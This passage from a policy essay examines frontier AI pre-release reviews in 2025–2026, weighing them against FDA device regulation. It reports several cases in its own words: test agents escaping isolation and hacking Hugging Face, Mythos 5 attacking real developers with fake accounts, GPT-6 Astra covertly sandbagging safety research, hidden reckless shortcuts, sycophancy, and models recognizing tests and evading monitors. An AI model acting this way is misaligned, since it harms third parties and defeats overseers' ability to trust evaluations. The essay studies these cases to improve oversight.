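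The FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992, whereas the Commerce Department effectively forced the withdrawal of a frontier model within three days of its launch, using a power that Congress did not design for reviewing AI models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that the administration was pursuing its existing feud with Anthropic. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

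### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the export controls, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default, because limited access kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It described the preview as the quickest way to a general release.

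CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", which the White House denied. An official says in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that no such permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

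The official was right about the order, which rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market, so it had good reason not to treat a request as optional. The commerce secretary also undercut the White House's position by writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

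The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The think tank, which is left-leaning and critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries that a president could use the same power to hold back one company's model and let through a favored competitor's. That risk seems real, although neither episode shows that this happened.

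It is hard to say whether the 13-day preview made GPT-5.6 safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the talks with officials as collaborative and said that "many changes" had followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The delay was worthwhile if those changes closed serious gaps, but it achieved very little if OpenAI mostly adjusted filters that were already adequate. Outsiders would need a list of the changes to tell which happened.

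### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary process. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

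Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the group received 132 pages in September, nearly all of them blacked out. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of it secret. If it published its test of hacking ability, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry it most. That doesn't justify hiding how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public doesn't even know which models the framework covers. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

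Keeping the review rules secret also favors large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers had seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't read, so it is more likely to face an unexpected delay.

The results of the reviews may also be getting harder to see. Days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The FDA's public summaries leave out a lot, but researchers can still use them to count how many AI devices had clinical studies. They could not do the same for frontier models without published evaluations.

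### How long testers get

Developers tend to describe their testing in "weeks" without giving the first and last day, so few of the periods below are exact.

| Model | Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Safety checks by some testers | Before release in April 2025 | Less than a week |
| Claude Fable 5 | Red-teaming by the company, governments and private groups | Before June 9, 2026 | "Weeks", thousands of hours |
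| Claude Fable 5 | Government restrictions and retesting after launch | June 12 to June 30, 2026 | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's testing and strengthening of safeguards | Before June 26, 2026 | "Multiple weeks" |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, with CAISI testing | June 26 to July 9, 2026 | 13 days |

The o3 figure comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which reported that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Together, the figures suggest that testing time fell steeply between 2023 and 2025. They don't show a clear trend since then, because a week for some testers can't be compared directly with "multiple weeks" for a whole company.

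Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. Twenty-five people working 40 hours a week for four weeks put in 4,000 hours, and so do a hundred people in one week. But the larger team would probably find less, because people learn from attacks that fail, and the developer needs time to fix a weakness before testers can try again.

A company can shorten automated testing without running fewer attacks by using more chips at once, but it can't shorten the work of human experts in the same way. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on an older type of chip, to search for jailbreaks that would work across many situations. With 10,000 such chips, that would take about three days. OpenAI also used outside experts and planned to continue their testing during the preview.

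A useful disclosure would give the dates each outside group had access, the version it tested and how much the model changed afterwards. Three weeks with an early version may be worth less than one week with the version the public will use. Publishing this would take a developer almost no time and reveal little to attackers.

### Why developers and governments hurry

Rivalry with China was the main public argument against the 90-day draft. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a longer review need not slow work on the next model or military use of the current one. The developer can keep using its model for research while the government tests it, and the government has the model too. The developer does lose sales during the review, and foreign companies could win customers, but this is different from losing a technological lead.

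Domestic competition probably matters more from day to day. Axios reported that Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6. A company that waits for testers while its competitors launch may lose customers who would have stayed for a long time.

Short product cycles make each week of waiting more expensive. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 75 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between releases. OpenAI could still have released models just as often by building one while the government tested another, but each would have been older when it reached users. If every US developer faced the same wait, none would fall behind the others. This may be part of why Anthropic wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

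Investors presumably add to the pressure. Fox Business reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has more to lose from a long delay. This is a reason to suspect haste, but it doesn't show that any review was rushed.

The best argument for speed comes from people who defend computer systems. If a model can find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital would want to find it before a criminal does. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Because the government's window comes before trusted partners get access, a 90-day review could have kept defenders waiting for three months, while attackers might have obtained a similar model from another developer.

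But this supports early access for defenders more than early access for everyone. Suppose defenders need 20 days to find and patch the worst flaws. If attackers get the model on the same day, they have up to 20 days to use those flaws. If defenders get it three weeks earlier, attackers have almost no time to use them. A shorter government review followed by enough early access for defenders could be safer than a long review followed by a release to everyone at once.

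Choosing which defenders get early access then becomes a source of power, because a bank left out would have to defend itself with older tools than its competitors have. Anthropic and OpenAI used to pick their own partners. By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies and organizations could have early access, according to two people quoted in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve releases.

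### American testers before British ones

In September, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22. AISI has typically tested models before their public release.

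A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". That fits poorly with Fable 5, which both governments helped test in the weeks before its June launch, unless the Americans tested it first. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, which is a better reason.

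When two governments test a model one after the other, either the launch is delayed or the second government has less time. If each needs three weeks, testing takes three weeks in parallel but six in sequence. If the developer will wait only 30 days and the US takes 25, Britain gets five days. Much of the reason to have two teams is that the second may find what the first missed.

The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again give AISI early access. Still, the episode shows that a government request can be enough to remove a tester from a voluntary arrangement.

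### Voluntary delays

Some of the pressure to slow down comes from a developer. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

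As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Even a wait this short could matter, because Executive Order 14409 deals with release to outsiders, and a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before that. If the model tends to sabotage or deceive, it can do damage first inside the company that built it. The wait gives Anthropic's testers a chance to examine the model before it starts helping to build its successor.

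The training delay probably has a tiny effect on the wider race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other companies keep working, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. A voluntary delay can give a company time to secure its own models, but it can't do much about other companies' models. It also lasts only until the company thinks it can't wait any longer.

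### State laws and federal bills

State laws are harder for a company to abandon. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

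Illinois has gone further with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

None of these requirements sets a minimum time for testing before release. They may still discourage rushing, because a company that promises certain tests in a published framework can face consequences for skipping them. An annual audit is less useful for judging a particular launch, because a developer that releases a new model every 75 days could release four or five between audits.

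Proposals in Congress range from required testing to emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act as an example of a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. It also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covers security testing of frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to set rules for government control. The center wants any president who restricts a model to disclose the decision and defend it in court.

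Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Requiring proof in court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would make it hard to stop a model based on early warning signs. If the same test had applied to the June export controls, the government would probably have lost, because the jailbreak it acted on gave attackers little they couldn't get from older models.

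## What frontier AI reviews have caught and missed

The best evidence on what a longer review of a frontier model would find comes from a few cases in 2025 and 2026 that developers or outside testers described in some detail. For each case, it helps to know when the problem appeared, whether a test before release could have revealed it, whether more days of review would have helped, and what fixed it.

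### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The clearest success is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on February 24, and testers found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a few partners for defensive work, although its safety policy did not require this. The company announced the decision on April 7, six weeks after the first internal use.

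Hacking ability is one of the easier things for a review to find. Testers give the model software to break into, and if it succeeds, they know it has the ability. Showing that a model will never do something harmful takes far more evidence.

Outside testers agreed that the model was a real advance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In June, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

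That estimate mostly concerns exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations was 262 percent above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so they may simply have searched harder. In curl, a code library that people had already checked thoroughly, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

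Epoch AI also found that an early version of the model was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much better. A reviewer who saw only the early version would have underestimated the risk. More time would have helped only if Anthropic had also supplied the newer version.

The restriction gave defenders a limited time to start patching before other companies had models of this class. Anthropic expected many companies to have them within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

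### What a 24-hour check missed

Reviewers also missed something in the same model. Before letting staff use it as an agent on internal systems, Anthropic for the first time held a model back for 24 hours of testing. A team ran about a dozen kinds of checks, found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all involving early versions of the model. These versions took reckless shortcuts to finish their tasks and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Staff discovered the worst behavior by monitoring actual use.

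A longer check might have caught some of these problems, since Anthropic says the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures. But the testers also had trouble simulating the long working sessions in which the problems occurred. Only a small group had access during the check, so they tried the model on a narrower range of tasks than later users did.

Some of the behavior was also very rare. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the responses that Anthropic monitored, so testers would have needed at least 30,000 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Clearly dishonest behavior appeared in fewer than 2 in a million, so they would have needed at least 1.5 million for the same chance. A company with enough computers could generate that many responses quickly, but they would be of little use unless the test sessions resembled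 real work.

Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. The company says the final version is greatly improved but still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

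OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. The company gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and later called this "the wrong call".

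A longer user trial would probably have produced the same result, only more precisely. People often like being agreed with, at least at first, so their approval was a poor way to detect sycophancy. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, which it thinks helped cause the problem. The same preference could therefore make the model more sycophantic and improve its trial results.

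A few more days could have helped if OpenAI had used them to investigate what the testers disliked. It could have written prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea and compared how often the old and new versions agreed, which might have taken an afternoon.

OpenAI realized what had happened within three days. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI made this decision itself, whereas the government ordered the withdrawal of Anthropic's models a year later. The quick reversal limited the harm but could not undo any bad decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

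OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over a behavior problem even when the evidence is only qualitative and the measurements look good. For unfamiliar problems, that promise matters more than the new tests, because nobody will have written a test for them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with their usual safeguards reduced. The AI agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

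*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records.

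No pre-release review could have stopped the main model involved, because OpenAI never meant to release it. In a July 28 update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, had been released to the public on July 9, two days before the break-in, but the version in the test lacked the safeguards customers get. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. Reviewers who tested only the product as sold would therefore probably have seen very little of this behavior.

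OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff removed their access and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

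The break-in began on July 11, about six weeks after the first warning. The testing was causing the danger, so more days of it would not have helped. OpenAI needed someone to connect the warnings and stop the runs.

Better monitoring might have made that easier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had refined its monitoring after studying the incident. An alert also does little good if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did in June.

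The design of the test also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for saying they were stuck, would probably have reduced the incentive to cheat.

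*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face's team shut the agents out on July 13 without knowing who was behind the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems six days later. It has since paused some training, isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

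### Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test

Britain's AISI had a similar problem in the same month. It was testing seven models, including Claude Mythos 5, which was already in limited release. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models had internet access and their misuse filters were off.

AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

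This behavior does not seem to have been rare under the test's conditions. If AISI divided the runs evenly among the seven models, Mythos 5 had about 17 runs and misbehaved in roughly half. Anthropic or a government tester could have seen a failure that common within a day or so before release, but only with a similar setup. Many earlier testers had tried to get past the safeguards on Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model. Testers can learn a lot that way about what a criminal could do with the model, but perhaps little about what it does when it gets stuck on a task.

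*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI replayed the scenario to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought none of it was real. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

The excuse is more plausible for four other incidents that Anthropic found in tests one of its partners built. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI reports a similar mistake at Irregular, which tests OpenAI's models. A government that wants more testing also needs to make sure the tests are safe to run.

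AISI is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests. It has also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behavior it may have missed.

### Covert underperformance by GPT-6 Astra

On November 4, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, underperformed on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI compared performance on matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to improve AI capabilities and about 10 percent when it was safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

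The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model had about the tasks. Some involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. Unlike a refusal, a deliberately poor result can hide the fact that the work wasn't done properly, so a researcher may conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Its tests at Astra's launch had given some warning by showing that the model could sometimes underperform without detection. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that much of that evidence came from researchers deliberately pushing the model to evade monitoring, but the November report showed that Astra also did something similar in ordinary research.

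A comparison of matched tasks could have revealed the gap before release, since it grew during the model's training. About 490 independent items under each description would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 16 and 10 percent. The real number would be higher, because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, but a large developer could still run the test in a few days. The hard part was thinking of the comparison, and without it, extra weeks of ordinary testing would probably have shown only that Astra was mediocre at some difficult tasks.

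OpenAI had not found the exact cause when it published the report.

### Models that recognize tests

More testing usually gives reviewers more chances to see a failure, but it helps less if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better during tests.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real sessions, and testers can run 1,000 sessions a day. If the model behaves the same way in tests, they need three days for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Now suppose it recognizes some of the tests and always behaves well in those. If r is the share it recognizes, the chance of seeing a failure in n tests is

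1 − (1 − 0.001 × (1 − r))ⁿ.

If the model recognizes 29 percent of the tests, the testers need a little over four days. If it recognizes 90 percent, they need 30 days, and at 99 percent they need 300. The value of a delay depends on the chance that extra review finds the defect, and that chance falls to zero if the model recognizes every test.

By examining Mythos Preview's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test in about 29 percent of the records from its main set of behavioral tests, often without saying so. The model did not necessarily behave differently in all of them. But the average could also be misleading, because the model might recognize a staged opportunity to do something terrible much more often than a routine coding task. Tests for the most worrying behavior would then be less informative than tests of routine work.

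The problem seems to be getting worse. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentions being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made its tests less informative.

Models' ability to recognize tests also makes good results harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, since OpenAI had changed its training to discourage this conduct. It may also have recognized a test based on a famous incident. When AISI replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

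To work around this, testers can suppress the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, or give the model requests that real users have already made. Anthropic did both during its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview and still missed the worst behavior. Watching the model in real use, with limited access and someone ready to stop it, avoids the need for a convincing test, but the model can then do real harm.

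That approach depends on good monitoring, which is also getting harder. OpenAI says models like Astra could evade its monitors in adversarial conditions. It adds that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but this conclusion also comes from tests.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

| Problem | When it appeared | Could a test before release have shown it? | Would more days have helped? | What corrected it |
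|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Testing before release | Yes, and it did | Not needed | Restricted release |
| Mythos Preview's reckless actions | Internal use | Perhaps, with long and realistic sessions | Somewhat | Monitoring and changes to training |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Within days of release | Yes, with a specific test | Only to follow up testers' doubts | Withdrawal by OpenAI |
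| Hugging Face break-in | Internal tests, mainly of a model not meant for release | No release review applied to the main model | No, but stopping the tests would have | Hugging Face's security team, then OpenAI |
| Mythos 5's attacks on real targets | Testing after a limited release | Yes, in similar conditions | Probably not | The developer's refusal, then tighter test controls |
| Astra's covert underperformance | Reported after release | Yes, with matched tasks | Probably not without that comparison | Cause not found at the time of the report |

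Extra days alone would probably have changed little in most of these cases. But the cases are not a fair sample, so they don't show that review time is unimportant. If a tester finds a serious weakness in the third week and the developer fixes it before launch, the public may never hear about it. Extra time could be preventing many such problems.

A handful of publicized incidents also can't show how often frontier AI reviews fail. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. If the withdrawn update was among them, the observed failure rate was one in five, but with so few updates the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 70 percent. That calculation also counts only the failure that became obvious, and an update that made the model slightly worse at handling medical questions might never have attracted enough attention to be withdrawn.

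Frontier models have no count comparable to device recalls. Recall counts measure safety imperfectly, but researchers can compare them with a public list of authorized devices, and manufacturers must report many corrections to the FDA. Nobody keeps a complete public list of frontier model releases, updates and internal versions, and developers and testers have no shared definition of a failed review. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, could count as one failure, as two because two models took part, or as none because OpenAI never planned to release the main model.

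## Which lessons carry over from devices to frontier models

Researchers can't yet measure whether longer reviews make frontier models safer, because nobody counts failed reviews of those models. Medical devices are the closest substitute, since the FDA has reviewed AI products for thirty years and outsiders can check much of its record. But an inference from devices to frontier models holds only where the two are alike in the ways the inference depends on.

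### Comparing a new model with the last one

Frontier developers release new versions every few months, and testing each one from scratch is expensive. They may be tempted to show only that the new version is no more dangerous than the last, much as BrainFlag's maker compared its software with a competitor's.

The European Union already accepts a version of this argument. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories normally have to let independent outsiders test their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they can skip this if a model has been proven comparably safe to an earlier one, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The earlier model must itself have met the code,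 and the comparison rests partly on benchmark results, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer can show that the large model is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it can rely on that result for all three. This is a good use of comparison, because the smaller models can presumably do less harm than the fully tested one.

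Comparing a new system with an older one is riskier when the change between them only looks minor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a diagnostic tool with the same model and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface is new, so the maker infers that the tool is safe. According to the paper, such analogies weaken as the two systems' designs or settings diverge, but even a new interface can harm patients. Makers have recalled AI devices that could show flipped images or bring up the wrong patient.

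A developer can measure part of the change between two versions. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, defines behavioral drift as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)].

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If a developer runs 10,000 saved requests through both versions and the outcome type changes for 200, the drift is 2 percent, and reviewers can read only those 200 cases. But if both versions answer a question about a software flaw, and only the new version's answer contains a working attack, the statistic doesn't count this as a change. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the content of the answers and adding fresh requests that differ from the saved ones.

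New capabilities invalidate comparisons with earlier models. If no earlier model could find unknown flaws in an operating system, their good behavior is not evidence about a model that can. New tendencies create a similar problem, since a reviewer who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result would have missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance.

"Similar to the last model" is therefore a sound argument when evaluators tested the last model in full, the new one is no more capable in any dangerous area, and both have the same safeguards, tools and users. A smaller version of the last model, or the same model with a patched filter, may qualify. A new flagship model usually won't, since greater ability is the main reason to release it.

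Even when each comparison is sound, small declines can add up to a large one, as in a chain of predicate devices. Suppose a model blocks 99 percent of attempts to misuse it, and reviewers accept any update that is no more than 0.2 percentage points worse. After five updates that each lose the full 0.2 points, the model blocks 98 percent, and twice as many attempts succeed. At one release every 75 days, this would take about a year. Reviewers could prevent it by comparing every update with the last fully tested model and setting a fixed minimum for the share of attempts blocked.

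### Differences that change the value of review

BrainFlag's reviewers had one purpose to test, whereas a frontier model has thousands. But reviewers of frontier models wouldn't have to answer every question the FDA asks. The FDA needs evidence that a device works because patients can't easily judge that for themselves. People who use a model to write code soon find out whether it helps, so a safety review could let customers judge usefulness and test only for a short list of severe harms, such as hacking and help with making pathogens. That list might be incomplete, just as OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

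This difference also weakens the best evidence from medical devices for long waits before approval. The American stent trials were worth the delay because doctors learned from them which stents worked. Both regions already required evidence of safety, so the trials don't support a longer safety review of a chatbot.

A model can do far more harm than a device, but delaying it can also deprive people of far more benefit, because hundreds of millions of them may be waiting for it. If the possible harm and the loss from delay were both a thousand times larger, extra review would be worthwhile in the same cases as before. That changes when the possible harm grows faster than the loss from delay. For example, a 5 percent chance of 100 units of harm is an expected harm of 5 units, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 units is an expected harm of 100. Past releases are a poor guide to harm this rare.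 If developers made 15 major releases without a disaster, the chance of one at each release could still be as high as 18 percent.

It also matters whether anyone can withdraw the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on servers the developer controls, but once a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are published, anyone can keep a copy.

Suppose a flaw does 10 units of harm a day. If a developer takes four days to notice it and withdraw a hosted model, the harm totals 40 units. If the weights are published and people use copies for two years, the harm totals 7,300 units. Suppose also that 5 percent of models have such a flaw and an extra month of review finds it 20 percent of the time. That month prevents an average of 0.4 units of harm for a hosted model and 73 for a published one. If the delay itself causes 5 units of harm, the extra review is justified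 only for the published model.

Published weights are hard to withdraw, as implants are, but a surgeon can at least find the patients who have an implant. A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but that doesn't help if a criminal needs it for only one afternoon. The developer also couldn't recall a hosted model if thieves had copied its weights.

BrainFlag can't hurt a patient while it is still on its maker's computers, but a frontier model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A review that begins when the developer wants to launch may therefore come too late. The closest parallel in device regulation is the rule for clinical studies, under which a maker may need permission from the FDA and an ethics board before it tries a device on anyone. A similar rule could require developers to get permission before they run hacking tests with reduced safeguards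 or let a model help build its successor.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new AI rules but considers evaluating internal models before they help build successors more practical, at least in principle, than banning self-improving AI. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

Those questions are hard because there is little agreement on what a passing test proves. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, US rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

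BrainFlag also processes a stored scan the same way as a new one, whereas a frontier model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen built 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. A model could behave similarly without its developers intending it. The EU code calls for developers to show that their test results fairly indicate behavior outside the test, for example by documenting how the two settings differ. This request is sensible, but it doesn't specify how large a difference regulators should accept.

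### The case for an FDA-like agency

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon played down the remark, but researchers had worked on the idea for years.

*Certified Safe* bases its plan mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model that used more than a set amount of computing power, partly so that the regulator could check the developer's defenses against theft. During training, the developer and regulator would list safety requirements and plan experiments to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would verify them. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would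 issue a permit with conditions for its use and could order a recall later.

The plan would give developers a reason to share what they know. *Certified Safe* quotes Carpenter and Ezell (2024), who point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a company with more products to launch has good reason to behave well in front of the regulator. They also expect companies to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than their own. (Carpenter also led the studies of drug approvals near FDA deadlines.)

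*Certified Safe* also describes the disaster that led Congress to require safety evidence for new drugs. In 1937, an American company tested a liquid medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. An outside reviewer is most useful in a case like this, when a known test would reveal the danger and the company hasn't run it. Reviewers would have had more trouble detecting Astra's covert underperformance, because they would first have had to think of the right comparison.

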